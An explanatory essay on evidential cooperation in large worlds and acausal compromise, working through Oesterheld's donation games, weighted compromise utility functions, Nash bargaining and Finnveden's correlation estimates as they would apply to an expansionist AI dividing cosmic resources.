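# How acausal compromise would change an expansionist AI's use of cosmic resources

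## Why an AI might count the values of civilizations it will never meet

In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), an agent promotes the values of distant agents because its choice to do so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere do the same. The agents never meet or communicate. Oesterheld (2017) was the first to discuss the idea at length, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, and called it multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR). The later literature is small. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group that hosts the paper, lists later work in its *Overview* and does not currently include ECL among its research priorities.

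Oesterheld wrote mainly for human altruists, who control very little of the universe, but an advanced AI might control billions of galaxies. If it accepted the argument, it would manage them under an acausal compromise. In such a compromise, each party reasons alone about what similar agents decide and arrives at a division of resources that serves several value systems.

### The expansionist default

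An expansionist AI is an AI, or a civilization run by one, that by default settles all the space it can reach and uses the resources for its own values. *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (2018), a paper on how astronomers might detect such expansion, uses a similar concept, "ambitious technological life", which seeks to maximize its access to resources. An expansionist AI's values can be almost anything. One aligned with its makers might fill its region with copies of them, while a misaligned one might make paperclips, the standard example of an unintended goal. Paperclips and copies of the makers are both own goods, meaning things that only one value system wants.

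For anyone who controls the output of a star, expansion on this scale seems to require little energy. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a design that starts by dismantling Mercury and turning it into a swarm of solar collectors, which takes about 31 years on the paper's assumptions. The swarm then powers launchers that fire probes directly at every reachable galaxy. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, a machine that uses local material to build copies of itself and whatever else the project needs. At 80% of the speed of light, with fusion rockets for braking, sending two probes to each of about 760 million galaxies would use about six hours of the swarm's power. At half the speed of light the probes could reach about 116 million galaxies, and at 99% about 4.1 billion. If each replicator weighed 500 tons, the launches would need 11,400 years of power instead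 of six hours, which is still very little time on a cosmic scale. The paper identifies rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as the design's weak points. With ten times as many large dust grains, probes would struggle to get beyond the nearest galaxies.

An AI might expand even if it had little use for the territory. The motives Armstrong and Sandberg list include protecting against local disasters and stopping rivals or breakaway groups from getting there first. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) describes staying at home as less stable than expanding, because a large civilization stays at home only if every part of it agrees to, while a single launch of one fast, self-replicating craft is enough for expansion.

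Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated how much a civilization setting out from Earth now could ever affect, which limits what an expansionist AI could gain. Even at the speed of light, such a civilization could reach only a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. That sphere contains about 20 billion galaxies, with 10^21 to 10^23 stars in total, whose combined light is about 4 × 10^46 watts, or 10^20 times the output of the Sun. Ships traveling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

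An AI may also gain by waiting. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, and an AI that wants to compute as much as possible may do best to store its energy until the universe cools. According to Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, this could multiply the achievable computation by 10^30. Delaying departure puts about three more galaxies out of reach each year, only one five-billionth of the total. An AI that spent a million years on decision theory before its first launch would lose about 0.02% of its galaxies.

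The expansion of space that takes those galaxies away also keeps most civilizations apart permanently. Distances between groups of galaxies grow at an accelerating rate, so a light signal sent today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Two civilizations that set out today at nearly the speed of light can meet only if their homes are within twice that distance of each other, about 33 billion light years. Even light that set out at the Big Bang can reach only places now within 62.9 billion light years, so civilizations whose homes are now more than twice that far apart, about 126 billion light years, can never meet, however early they set out. In about 150 billion years, every group of galaxies will be cut off from every other. Ord derives these limits from the standard cosmological model and warns that they would need recalculating if the acceleration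 does not last.

Cosmologists generally expect the pattern of galaxies to continue far outside all of these spheres. The Nautilus article *Could the Universe Be Finite?* treats an infinite universe as the reasonable default, and Ord notes that even a finite universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe. If civilizations arise at a roughly steady rate per unit of volume, nearly all of them are out of any given AI's reach. The AI can't take their resources or bargain for them, and by default it ignores these civilizations.

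### The donation game

The argument for counting these values starts with a game about cooperation among strangers, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983 and Oesterheld adapts. In Oesterheld's version, twenty people each receive a letter and must reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect) without talking to one another. Each C pays every other player $2, and each D pays its sender $5. The players care only about their own bank balances, and the organizer tells them that he picked them because they think alike about odd problems like this one.

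If everyone cooperates, each player gets $2 from each of the 19 others, or $38. If everyone defects, each gets $5. A lone defector gets the most, $38 + $5 = $43, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If k of the other players cooperate, a player gets 2k dollars by answering C and 2k + 5 by answering D, so D is $5 better whatever k is.

That settles the matter under causal decision theory, the view that an agent should weigh only what its action would cause. A player's letter can't change what the others write, so she should treat k as fixed and take the extra $5. If all twenty players reason this way, each gets $5 instead of the $38 they could have had.

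Now suppose the other 19 are exact copies of the player, deciding in identical circumstances. D still pays $5 more for any fixed k, but she can no longer sensibly hold k fixed while varying her own answer, because if she writes C, so do they. Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds superrationality, and he denied that it involves any strange form of causation. Schoolchildren work out 507 divided by 13 rather than choosing the answer, and a child who gets 39 can infer that other competent children will too.

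The argument also works when players are much less correlated than exact copies, where correlation means how strongly one agent's choice is evidence about another's. Let p be a player's estimate of the probability that any given other player will cooperate if she does, and q her estimate if she defects. Her expected payoff is 38p from cooperating and 38q + 5 from defecting. Cooperating is better when p − q, which is one way to express correlation, is greater than 5/38, or about 0.13. So she should cooperate if she thinks the others are each over 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate when she cooperates than when she defects.

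This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how well things are likely to go given that the agent takes it. Functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of a procedure that other agents may also run, gives the same answer for copies. Many philosophers accept neither theory. In the survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% sided with causal decision theory on Newcomb's problem, the best-known test case, and about 20% sided against it.

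People don't seem to reason superrationally by instinct either. When Hofstadter ran a game of this type with 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected and 6 cooperated. The cooperators whose reasons he reported had other motives, such as not wanting to appear in print as a defector. One defector had lost sleep trying to justify cooperating but couldn't, because he thought his choice wouldn't affect what anyone else chose. But the argument is about how agents ought to decide, so an AI could accept it even if few humans do.

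In one variation of the game, a player is about to mail in her choice to cooperate when a postal worker with an excellent record of prediction tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. She now learns almost nothing new about their choices from her own, and she would get $2 by cooperating or $7 by defecting. But the postal worker has given every player similar news, so nearly everyone defects. Although the information would help any one player, giving it to everyone leaves the group worse off. People usually have plenty of such information about one another, which is why Oesterheld thinks superrationality has few applications on Earth. An AI has no reports about civilizations beyond the cosmic horizon, and its own reasoning may be some of the best evidence it can get about them.

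### From twenty players to a large universe

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) treats civilizations in a large universe as players in a similar game. The argument has four premises, and it can fail at any of them.

*Many agents exist.* This would be true if the universe is infinite, if it goes through endless cycles of expansion and collapse, if inflation keeps producing new regions with different constants, or if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. Any one of these is enough, and the AI does not need to be certain of it. Oesterheld argues that an AI that gives even odds to a large universe should still focus mostly on that possibility, because its decision matters far more if many similar agents exist. (The reverse can hold for an agent that cares about average welfare, which one civilization influences more in a small universe.) An AI that worked out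 the compromise for itself could also abandon it if it discovered that nobody else was there.

*Some of them reason alike.* The agents must make decisions in similar ways, but they can want quite different things. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* gives the example of two agents who can each press a button, one to get apples and the other to get money. If the first wants the apples as much as the second wants the money, they face the same decision. A paperclip maximizer and an AI devoted to human welfare could likewise use the same decision theory, and the decisions of two AIs built explicitly on one decision theory might correlate more strongly than those of two humans. This is probably the most disputed premise. DiGiovanni's *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025) argues that agents may correlate much more with those who share their values than with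 those who do not.

*They hold different, universe-wide values.* If all the correlated agents wanted the same things, each would already serve the others by pursuing its own goals. Their values must also be universe-wide, meaning that they care about what happens in places they can never affect or observe. A paperclip maximizer has such values if it wants as many paperclips as possible to exist anywhere. If it counts only the paperclips in its own region, distant civilizations can do nothing for it, so it has nothing to gain from a compromise. Oesterheld imagines a species, the Namuhs, who think a great deal about acausal cooperation but care only about other Namuhs, and who live in a part of the multiverse with different physical laws. Even though their decision theory is sound, we cannot help them, because no Namuh could exist here. The evidence on whether human values are universe-wide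 is mixed. Many ethical theories hold that distance doesn't affect how much suffering matters, but people in rich countries who would save a child from a nearby pond give little to children far away.

*Each can help the others while giving up little of what it values.* If one unit of help always required the giver to lose one unit of its own value, even perfectly correlated agents would gain nothing by swapping. Oesterheld illustrates the favourable case with an agent who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives where little of it remains. She can reduce it a bit further, for a gain of 1 by her own measure, or use the same effort to set up a happy society that makes art, does science and explores new technologies, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about such things. Another agent, in a different part of the universe, values art and interestingness. Her world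 already contains most of what could interest her, but also war, loneliness and suffering wild animals, which she could relieve with little loss to her own aims. Both face diminishing returns on their own values, and each can do a great deal for the other's.

Suppose each gains 1 if both look after their own values, and 100 if both help each other. By the same reasoning as in the donation game, helping is worthwhile when it raises the other's probability of helping by more than 1 percentage point.

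*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) considers n agents and writes an agent's expected utility as what it produces for its own values at home, plus n − 1 times what it expects an average other agent to produce for those values. When n is large, what happens at home matters little to the total. If an AI's civilization is one of 1,000 similar ones, its values might gain or lose in 999 places besides its own.

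Some of those places may belong to AIs with the same values, which reduces the expected gain from compromise. An AI's decision to compromise is evidence that they will compromise too, and their regions will then yield less of what they all want. Treutlein's condition for a gain is therefore that the expected help from agents with other values, weighted by how common they are, exceeds the sacrifice of agents who share one's own, weighted in the same way. The suffering reducer's figures give a simple example if there are only two value systems and her decision is equally correlated with those of the holders of each. If a fraction f of the others are art lovers, she expects to gain 100f and lose 1 − f, so she benefits overall when f is above 1/101. If the ratio were 2 to 1 instead of 100 to 1, art lovers would have to make up more than a third of the population.

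### Help without reciprocity

The two agents in the example help each other, but cooperation doesn't require this. Oesterheld shows this with a donation circle of six players, each of whom can either give $5 to the next player or keep $2. Nobody can repay the player who helps her. But if the players think alike, however many there are, a player who gives can expect the player before her to give too. She then ends up with $5, whereas each player would get only $2 if they all kept the money.

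In a donation ladder, the players stand in a long line and help travels in only one direction, so it never returns to the giver. A player who does not know her position probably has a predecessor in the same situation, so she has the same reason to give. Knowing their positions can stop players from giving. The first player has no predecessor, so she keeps her $2. The second player can foresee this and keeps hers, and so on down the line, unless the players follow a policy they would have adopted before learning their positions.

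An expansionist AI therefore does not have to find a civilization that wants to exchange favours with it. It might help other values when doing so takes few resources, even if their holders cannot help in return, perhaps because they are technologically weak or have never heard of values like the AI's. The AI gains if civilizations elsewhere that are best placed to help *its* values follow the same policy. Oesterheld would exclude only agents who do not cooperate superrationally at all, because excluding them gives cooperators no reason to fear being excluded themselves.

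The AI also has nobody to monitor. If it planned to take the benefits while others did the work, that plan would itself be evidence that similar AIs were planning the same thing. This is why the $43 payoff loses its appeal among close copies. With weaker correlation, some agents may well defect while others cooperate. The AI will never learn which ones defected, but it has to allow for them in its estimate of p − q.

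### Acausal trade and trade on contact

Acausal trade is an older and more demanding idea. In the usual version, two agents cannot communicate, but each has a model of the other, for instance because it knows the other's source code. Each adopts a policy of cooperating if and only if the other does. To predict its partner, an agent has to predict what the partner predicts about it, which leads to a loop. Some pairs of programs that can read each other's code provably escape this loop and cooperate.

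Under ECL, the AI does not need to model other agents or even identify them. It treats its own decision as evidence of what similar reasoners decide. CLR points out that this makes ECL easier in one respect, because the AI doesn't need to be able to simulate an alien mind, but harder in another, because its decision has to be informative about agents whose goals differ from its own, which is far from obvious.

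It is unclear how sharply ECL differs from acausal trade. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, an FAQ from February 2024, distinguishes them, but a commenter there objected that ECL brings back some of the recursion. An AI that changes its behaviour because of ECL now differs from a similar agent that has not considered ECL, so it must ask whether the two are still correlated after this reasoning. Oesterheld says that superrationality may be a special case of acausal trade in which the agents' knowledge already implies the correlation, so they do not need to model each other.

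Ordinary trade requires contact. Two AIs with a shared frontier can exchange goods, inspect each other's territory and retaliate against cheating, so even an AI that considers only the causal effects of its actions has good reason to trade. Each cooperates largely because the other will respond later to what it does now. An AI can do none of this with a civilization 200 billion light years away.

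An expansionist AI that accepted the argument for ECL could change its use of resources in four ways. It could divide them between its own values and those of others according to how much each set of values would gain from an additional unit. It could make consensus goods, which many value systems want at least a little, no matter where the goods are. It could leave some regions unsettled. And it could spare living worlds, and places where life might still arise, that it would otherwise take apart for material.

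## How much weight other civilizations' values would get

How far an AI would go in any of these directions depends on how much weight it gives a gain for a distant civilization's values relative to a gain for its own. If the two count equally, it should use resources for other values whenever they would benefit even slightly more than its own. If a distant gain counts for only a twentieth as much, the AI will mostly use its resources as it would have without the compromise.

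### Equal civilizations with perfect correlation

Suppose there are 1,000 civilizations with equal resources, each run by an AI. Each AI wants different goods and gets 1 unit of value per unit of resource it spends on the goods it wants. This example is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many civilizations exist or how unequal they are.

Oesterheld considers a case where each AI comes across an opportunity to help other values. It can produce either b_u units of value for itself or b_other units for each of k partners, drawn at random from the n participating civilizations (its own included). He assumes that all n decisions are perfectly correlated, that helping one value system neither helps nor harms the others, and that a unit of value means the same for everyone.

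If the AI helps itself, all the others help themselves too, and it gets b_u. If it helps others, all n AIs do the same, and each has a k/n chance of picking it as a beneficiary. Its expected benefit is then n × (k/n) × b_other = k·b_other, so it should help others whenever k·b_other > b_u. The number of civilizations cancels out because a larger population contains more givers, but each is less likely to pick any particular recipient.

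In the common example, b_u is 1 for a unit of resource. An AI should use the unit for others if it could give one partner 1.2 units of value, or four partners 0.3 units each. It should keep the unit if it could give only 0.9 units to a single partner. Its own values get no priority, which is a much stronger conclusion than that it should occasionally do distant strangers favours that take few resources.

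### One function for everyone

The rule is this simple only because everyone faces the same choice. Oesterheld illustrates the problem that arises when choices differ with an example of three players who own cake. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry and has one cake of each. Player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla but has three vanilla cakes. Player 3 likes both equally and has one strawberry cake. They think alike, can't talk, and must send their gifts before receiving any. All three would be better off if player 1 ended up with one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 with one strawberry and player 3 with two vanilla. But infinitely many other divisions would also make everyone better off, so if player 1 sends player 2 some strawberry cake, it is unclear how much vanilla she should expect in return.

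Oesterheld's answer is that each partner should adopt the same compromise utility function, u*, and maximize it in its own region. He asks only one thing of this function. If every partner likes one prospect at least as much as another, u* must rank it at least as high. By a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, u* must then be equivalent to a weighted sum of the partners' utility functions:

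u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

Here uᵢ is the utility function of civilization i, and λᵢ ≥ 0 is its weight. Roughly, the condition means that u* can depend only on each partner's expected utility. If a coin toss decides between two outcomes, each partner's expected utility is the average of its utilities for those outcomes, and the same must hold for u*. The only functions with this property are weighted sums, possibly with an added constant that doesn't affect any choice.

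The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so an AI could satisfy it by putting all the weight on its own values. But if the partners use different weights, they lose some of the possible gains. Suppose two AIs each count the other's values half as much as their own, and each can produce either 1 unit for itself or 1.5 units for the other. Each produces for itself, because it values 1.5 units for the other at only 0.75. Each ends up with 1 unit, when both would have had 1.5 if they had produced for each other.

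Oesterheld suspected that any such bias is wasteful but did not prove it formally. Treutlein later did, for utilities that add up across regions and trade off smoothly against each other. As in ordinary trade, both sides can gain when exchange rates differ between regions. Suppose one region can give up 1 unit of value for A to make 2 more for B, while another can exchange them one for one. If the first makes 1 unit less for A, and the second makes 1.5 units more for A and 1.5 less for B, then A and B both gain half a unit. Such gains run out only when the exchange rate is the same everywhere, which happens when everyone uses the same weights.

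### A separate rule for each region

It might seem that an AI can't maximize a function of the whole universe when it can see only its own part. For many values, though, it doesn't have to. Suppose that each civilization's utility is a sum of contributions from the separate regions, and write uᵢⱼ(aⱼ) for what civilization i's values get from the action aⱼ in region j. Grouping the compromise utility function by region then gives

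u* = Σⱼ [ Σᵢ λᵢ uᵢⱼ(aⱼ) ]

Each bracket depends only on what happens in one region, so the AI in region j can maximize its own bracket and ignore the others. For each possible action, it multiplies the value of the action's local effects under each value system by that system's weight, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. It doesn't need to know what its partners are doing or whether they have started.

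Total utilitarianism, which adds up welfare wherever it occurs, splits in this way, as does the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, but average utilitarianism does not. Oesterheld's clearest exception is an agent who wants at least one proof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere and does not care about duplicates. For this agent, the value of a proof in one region depends on whether anyone else is working on one.

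Partners who can't communicate can still handle such cases by randomizing. Oesterheld adapts a puzzle of Hofstadter's in which twenty people may each send in their name, and each sender wins a billion dollars if exactly five do. If they all reason alike, their best strategy is for each to send their name with a probability of 1/4, which gives them about a 20% chance of success. Getting at least one proof is much easier. In the common example, if each AI worked on the proof with a probability of 0.5%, about five would work on it on average, and there would be a 99.3% chance that at least one did.

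Ties between equally good actions can also cause trouble. If two AIs can both exchange their values at exactly the same fixed rate, many pairs of actions produce the same compromise. Each AI might choose an action from a different pair, and the combination could leave one of them worse off than without a compromise. Treutlein thinks exact ties of this kind are unlikely in practice.

The local rule still requires a lot of information about what other civilizations want. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* recommends heuristics that approximate the compromise utility function, because consulting a detailed model of it for every decision would be far too noisy and laborious. That advice was for humans, but an AI that could do the calculations might still lack the data. One of Oesterheld's heuristics is that opposed preferences cancel. If 300 of the 1,000 civilizations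 wanted as many monuments as possible and another 300 wanted equally strongly that there be none, no partner should devote resources to either side. Another is to favour values that can rarely be advanced when a good opportunity to advance them arises, since their holders would otherwise gain little from taking part.

### Choosing the weights

Equal weighting, which seems the obvious choice, has no fixed meaning until its proponents specify how to put the utility functions on a common scale. An agent's choices determine its utility function only up to scale. Player 2's taste for cake could be written as 4 points per strawberry cake and 1 per vanilla, or as 400 and 100. She would make the same choices either way, but in an unweighted sum the second version would give her a hundred times the influence.

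Range normalization sets each partner's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. This is impossible for values with no upper limit, such as wanting ever more paperclips in an infinite universe. Even where it works, it can strongly favour some partners. If one partner cares almost entirely about a state of affairs that is hardly ever attainable, and another simply divides outcomes into good and bad, most decisions can move the second partner's score from 0 to 1 but barely change the first's. The compromise would therefore nearly always serve the second.

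Differences in wealth create a further problem, which Oesterheld illustrates with a beggar and a millionaire. Suppose the millionaire has $1,000,000, the beggar has $100, and under equal weights they spend half of their combined money on each person's wishes. The millionaire would give up almost half of her money and get only $50 from the beggar in return, so she has no reason to agree. The beggar would gladly accept, but his acceptance is little evidence that millionaires would too. An AI with a billion galaxies would be in the millionaire's position toward a civilization that never left its home star.

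Such an AI might still help the weak civilization, as in the donation ladder. It has reason to refuse only if a general policy of giving such help leads to worse outcomes by its own values.

Oesterheld sees more promise in variance normalization, which rescales the utility functions so that they vary equally across the possible outcomes. Under certain assumptions, this is the only method that gives every partner equal voting power. But Treutlein gives an example where it leaves one partner worse off. Player 1 can give up 1 unit of utility so that player 2 gains 3. Player 2 has nothing to offer in return, because her only alternative to her default action would reduce her own utility by 1 and player 1's by 3. The two utility functions already have equal variance, and their sum is highest when player 1 gives up the unit and gets nothing back.

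Another way to be impartial is to choose the weights so that everyone expects the same gain from the compromise. Oesterheld considers this the most direct approach, but he leaves some details open, including what to count as the outcome without a compromise and how to allow for resources and numbers, since a value system that contributes more should probably gain more. The method still requires comparing utilities between partners, but a mistake in the comparison only divides the gains unevenly and doesn't turn anyone's gain into a loss. However, suitable weights may not exist. In the cake example, each flavour would go entirely to whoever had the highest weighted liking for it. With two flavours and three players, someone would get no cake unless there was a tie.

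Treutlein prefers to choose the outcome first and work out the weights afterwards. He treats the compromise as a bargaining problem and favours the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of everyone's gains:

(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ)

Here xᵢ is partner i's utility under the compromise and dᵢ is its utility at the disagreement point, the outcome without a deal. Only outcomes that give every partner at least dᵢ are allowed, so the compromise can't leave the millionaire worse off than having no deal. The scale of the utility functions doesn't matter. Multiplying player 2's utilities by 100 would multiply the product by 100 for every division, so the same division would still be best.

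In Treutlein's example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice gets 1 unit of utility from each unit spent on her values. Bob's values have diminishing returns within each region, so spending y units on them in a region gives him √(2y). If each serves only their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.16. Under the Nash bargaining solution, Alice spends 1.85 of her units on Bob's values and Bob spends 3.15 of his on hers. Alice's utility rises to 11.3 and Bob's to about 3.85. The implied weights are 1 on Alice's utility and about 1.92 on Bob's. If each of them maximizes this weighted sum in their own region, they reach the same division without consulting each other.

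Since the partners can't bargain, a solution is useful only if similar reasoners are likely to arrive at the same one. Treutlein thinks the Nash bargaining solution is a good candidate because it is simple, follows from plausible axioms, and is also the outcome of several models of real negotiation. It also gives more to values with more adherents. If two of three partners want the same thing, their shared goal gets two thirds of the surplus. The main alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, would give it half.

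One weakness of the Nash solution is that some partners may do better in a smaller group. In one of Treutlein's examples, three partners would each get 3 units without a deal. The Nash solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, although the third can do little for the others. The first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. When utilities add up across regions, there is always a division that no subgroup has reason to leave. But that division may leave a partner worse off than if nobody had cooperated, because two others can gain by giving up projects that happened to benefit that partner.

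The right weights also depend on what the partners know when they choose them. Oesterheld imagines two agents who will each control part of the output of a cake machine. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, the other has the opposite preference, and neither knows yet which flavour the machine makes. Each will be able to keep one cake or send 1.2 cakes to the other. If a favourite cake is worth 2, the other kind is worth 1, and the two flavours are equally likely, each agent expects 1.5 without a compromise. If they learn the flavour first and then pick weights that give both of them something, they send their cakes to each other, and each averages 1.8. If they commit to equal weights before learning the flavour, whoever prefers it gets all the cake, and each expects 2.2.

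An AI that discovers it has an unusually rich region might likewise want to change the terms of the compromise, but it would do better on average if its policy were to keep them. Oesterheld doubts that such discoveries would shift the weights much, since one region reveals little about opportunities elsewhere. Treutlein replies that even an agent that settles the terms early has some beliefs about its prospects, and will join only if the deal looks good given those beliefs.

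### When nobody knows who is taking part

Alice and Bob know about each other, but an AI would have to guess which values exist elsewhere and which agents holding them reason as it does. Treutlein finds that, with many agents, those who stay out of the compromise affect the balance only if they are more common among holders of some values than others. If nine tenths of every group stay out, the AI expects nine tenths less help from agents with other values, but agents who share its values also give up nine tenths less, so the balance stays the same. If agents with other values are especially likely to stay out, the AI's expected gain falls.

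Oesterheld warns that it is unclear what happens when there are as many value systems as civilizations, which is the case in the common example. If only 100 of the 1,000 AIs take part, are perfectly correlated, and can't tell whose values belong to participants, each helps one civilization chosen at random from all 1,000. A participant can then expect to gain 100 × (1/1,000) × b_other, or a tenth of b_other. Oesterheld is right that an AI can tolerate many free riders, but here they raise the gain needed to make helping worthwhile. Each unit given up must produce more than 10 units for someone else, whereas before it had to produce only more than 1.

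An AI may also think that most similar agents share its values. Treutlein models this with two value systems that have equal resources and use the Nash solution. The table shows how much each gains from compromise, relative to pursuing only its own values, for two kinds of diminishing returns. The figures follow from his formulas, and the last column assumes a billion units of resources.

| Chance that another civilization holds the other values | Gain if value grows with the square root of resources | Gain if value grows with the logarithm of resources |
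|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

In the square-root case, the gain shrinks roughly with the square of the probability, which Stuart Armstrong called a "double decrease". At 25%, only a quarter of the other civilizations can offer the AI help, and each devotes a tenth of its resources to the other values instead of half. With logarithmic returns, the gain falls more slowly because even a small share of a large budget is worth a lot to whoever receives it.

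If each AI believes that 25% of the other civilizations hold the other values and the rest share its own, it in effect counts the other values a third as much as its own when it allocates resources. This is because it expects three quarters of those civilizations to give up resources for the other values, and only a quarter to help its own. The result is compatible with the case for common weights, since both AIs still give equal weight to each other's *expected* utility.

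### An estimate for partial correlation

A similar discount applies if an AI's choice is weaker evidence about agents with other values than about agents who share its own. Finnveden used a formula to estimate the size of this discount in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*. He was asking how much more humans should care about making misaligned AIs behave well toward distant civilizations, but the formula applies to any agent with universe-wide values.

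Suppose there are N civilizations, and let v(i) measure how far the agent's values overlap with those of civilization i. v(i) is 1 if the agent cares as much about benefits to that civilization's values as about benefits to its own, and 0 if it doesn't care about them at all. Let f be the average of v(i) over all civilizations. Even without ECL, the agent would value a benefit to a random civilization's values f times as much as an equal benefit to its own.

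Next, let c(i) be the probability that civilization i takes the analogous action because the agent's choice and its own are linked. Otherwise it acts independently. Suppose the agent can either benefit its own values by x units or benefit those of a random civilization by 1 unit. If it helps itself, each civilization i is more likely by c(i) to do the same, which is worth x·v(i) to the agent. The total is x·Σc(i)v(i). If it helps a random civilization, each of the others is more likely by c(i) to do likewise, which is worth f to the agent, for a total of f·Σc(i). The two options are equally good when

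x = f·Σc(i) / Σc(i)v(i)

To simplify this, let a be the average of c(i) weighted by v(i), and b the average weighted by 1 − v(i). So a is the agent's typical correlation with those who share its values, and b its typical correlation with those who do not. The formula becomes

x = f + (1 − f)·b/a

On average, a fraction f of a random civilization's values coincides with the agent's own and counts in full, while the remaining 1 − f counts at the relative correlation b/a. If the agent is equally correlated with everyone, as in Oesterheld's symmetric case, b/a and the total weight are both 1. Multiplying every c(i) by the same factor leaves b/a unchanged, so weak correlations don't reduce the weight if they are equally weak for both groups.

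Finnveden estimates f by considering what he would value on reflection. He gives a one-in-three chance that his values would be fairly simple, such as a form of hedonism, and that a third of evolved civilizations with universe-wide values might share them. Otherwise his values would be complex, and he would care about benefits to those civilizations about 10% as much as about benefits to his own. This gives f = 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1, or about 0.18. He guesses that b/a is 1/3, so the weight is 0.18 + 0.82/3, or about 0.45. That is about 2.5 times the 0.18 it would be without ECL. An agent with this weight should help a random civilization whenever it can do more than about 2.2 times as much for that civilization's values as for its own.

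Finnveden calls these inputs "pretty wild guesses" and says he feels clueless about b/a. He suspects that with much more thought he would put the increase between 1.5 and 10 times, but he didn't calculate this range separately. In *Implications of ECL*, he adds that the estimate depends heavily on his intuition that we would care a bit about alien values anyway.

The increase in weight cannot exceed 1/f, which is about 5.6 when f is 0.18, so a tenfold increase requires f to be 0.1 or less. If b/a is 1/3, a tenfold increase requires an f of about 0.036, and the final weight is only 0.36. A larger increase can therefore result in a smaller final weight. A paperclip maximizer that shares almost nothing with other civilizations has an f close to zero, so its weight on their values is roughly b/a. If b/a is 1/3, it should help them when it can do more than three times as much for them as for itself.

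Finnveden's b/a may also be the wrong figure for an AI. He left out civilizations run by misaligned AIs, assuming that human choices are not evidence about those AIs' choices, but other AIs could be an expansionist AI's main partners. He also assumed that civilizations face choices similar enough for a decision in one to have a clear counterpart in another, an assumption he calls a bit shaky. In *Asymmetric ECL*, he tries to work out which actions are analogous when agents face very unequal choices.

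The most serious doubt is whether b/a is close to 1/3. It is much lower if agents correlate mainly with those who share their values, as DiGiovanni suspects. He thinks this undermines ECL as a guide to action for humans and early AIs, and probably for advanced superintelligences too. A larger universe would not raise b/a, because it would add agents who share those values as well as agents who don't. If b/a were 0.05, the weight with Finnveden's f would be about 0.22, barely more than the 0.18 without ECL. A paperclip maximizer would then help a distant civilization only when it could do more than 20 times as much for that civilization's values as for its own.

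## When different marginal returns make a trade worthwhile

An AI that gives weight to other civilizations' values will change its plans only if some of its resources can do more for those values than for its own. Oesterheld's Maximizer Monarchs example describes a case where none can. A queen who wants as many paperclips as possible rules one universe, and a king who wants as many staples as possible rules another. Each has 100 tons of steel and knows that the other exists, and both use the same decision algorithm. Neither can convert one product into the other. If both set aside 30 tons for the other's favourite product, each still gets 100 tons' worth of their own. If one sets aside more, that monarch loses exactly what the other gains. Even perfect correlation between their decisions gives them no reason to change anything. The common example of 1,000 civilizations has the same problem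 if every AI can make every good equally well.

Trying to serve both goals can do harm. In Oesterheld's second version, the monarchs become more efficient as they make more of a product. Suppose, for illustration, that x tons of steel yield x²/100 crates. A monarch with 100 tons can make 100 crates of one product, or 25 crates of each by splitting the steel evenly. If both monarchs split their steel, the two universes will contain 50 crates of each product instead of 100. They could avoid this waste by each making only what the other wants, but they would be no better off than if each had made only what they wanted themselves.

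The queen may also be better at making paperclips than staples, or may not know exactly which kind of staple the king likes. Either would make trade less worthwhile. Oesterheld doubts that such advantages matter much for people today, because people with different goals mostly seek the same things first, such as money and political influence. That reason applies less to an AI that has finished expanding and is turning galaxies into final products, since it knows its own values in detail and can only guess at those of others. But specialization can also favour compromise. If several agents all want knowledge, fun, happiness and technology, and each is best at producing a different one, they may all do better if each concentrates on its specialty than if each pursues all four locally.

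### Diminishing returns within each region

The monarchs could trade if additional units of one of their products became less valuable as more of it piled up in the same place. Suppose that two AIs, L and S, each control a region with 100 units of resources. L has linear values and gets 1 unit of value from every unit of resources spent on its good in either region. S's value from a region is the square root of the amount spent there on its good, and its total value is the sum over the two regions. If each AI serves only itself, L gets 100 units of value and S gets √100, or 10.

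Suppose each region devotes t units to S's good and the rest to L's. L then gets 2(100 − t) and S gets 2√t. L is better off if t is below 50, and S is better off if t is above 25, so both gain from any amount in between.

| Units for S's good in each region | Value for L | Value for S |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 100 | 10 |
| 25 | 150 | 10 |
| 36 | 128 | 12 |
| 37 | 126 | 12.2 |
| 50 | 100 | 14.1 |

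The Nash bargaining solution picks a t of about 37.

Both can gain because S already has so much of its good at home that more adds little value, while L's region has none. The hundredth unit S spends at home adds only 0.05 to S's value, while the first unit L spends on S's good adds 1. When t is 36, S gives up 64 of its 100 units, which reduces its value at home from 10 to 6, but it gains 6 from L's region.

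Treutlein points out that an agent that has served only itself can often start helping others at almost no loss, an idea he credits to Robin Hanson, who called it marginal charity. How far the exchange can go depends on how quickly the loss per unit given rises. S loses 0.05 units of value on the first unit it gives L and about 0.08 on the 64th, so it can give a lot. If the loss rose steeply from the start, the best trade would be tiny. In the monarchs' case, the giver loses as much as the recipient gains, starting with the first ton.

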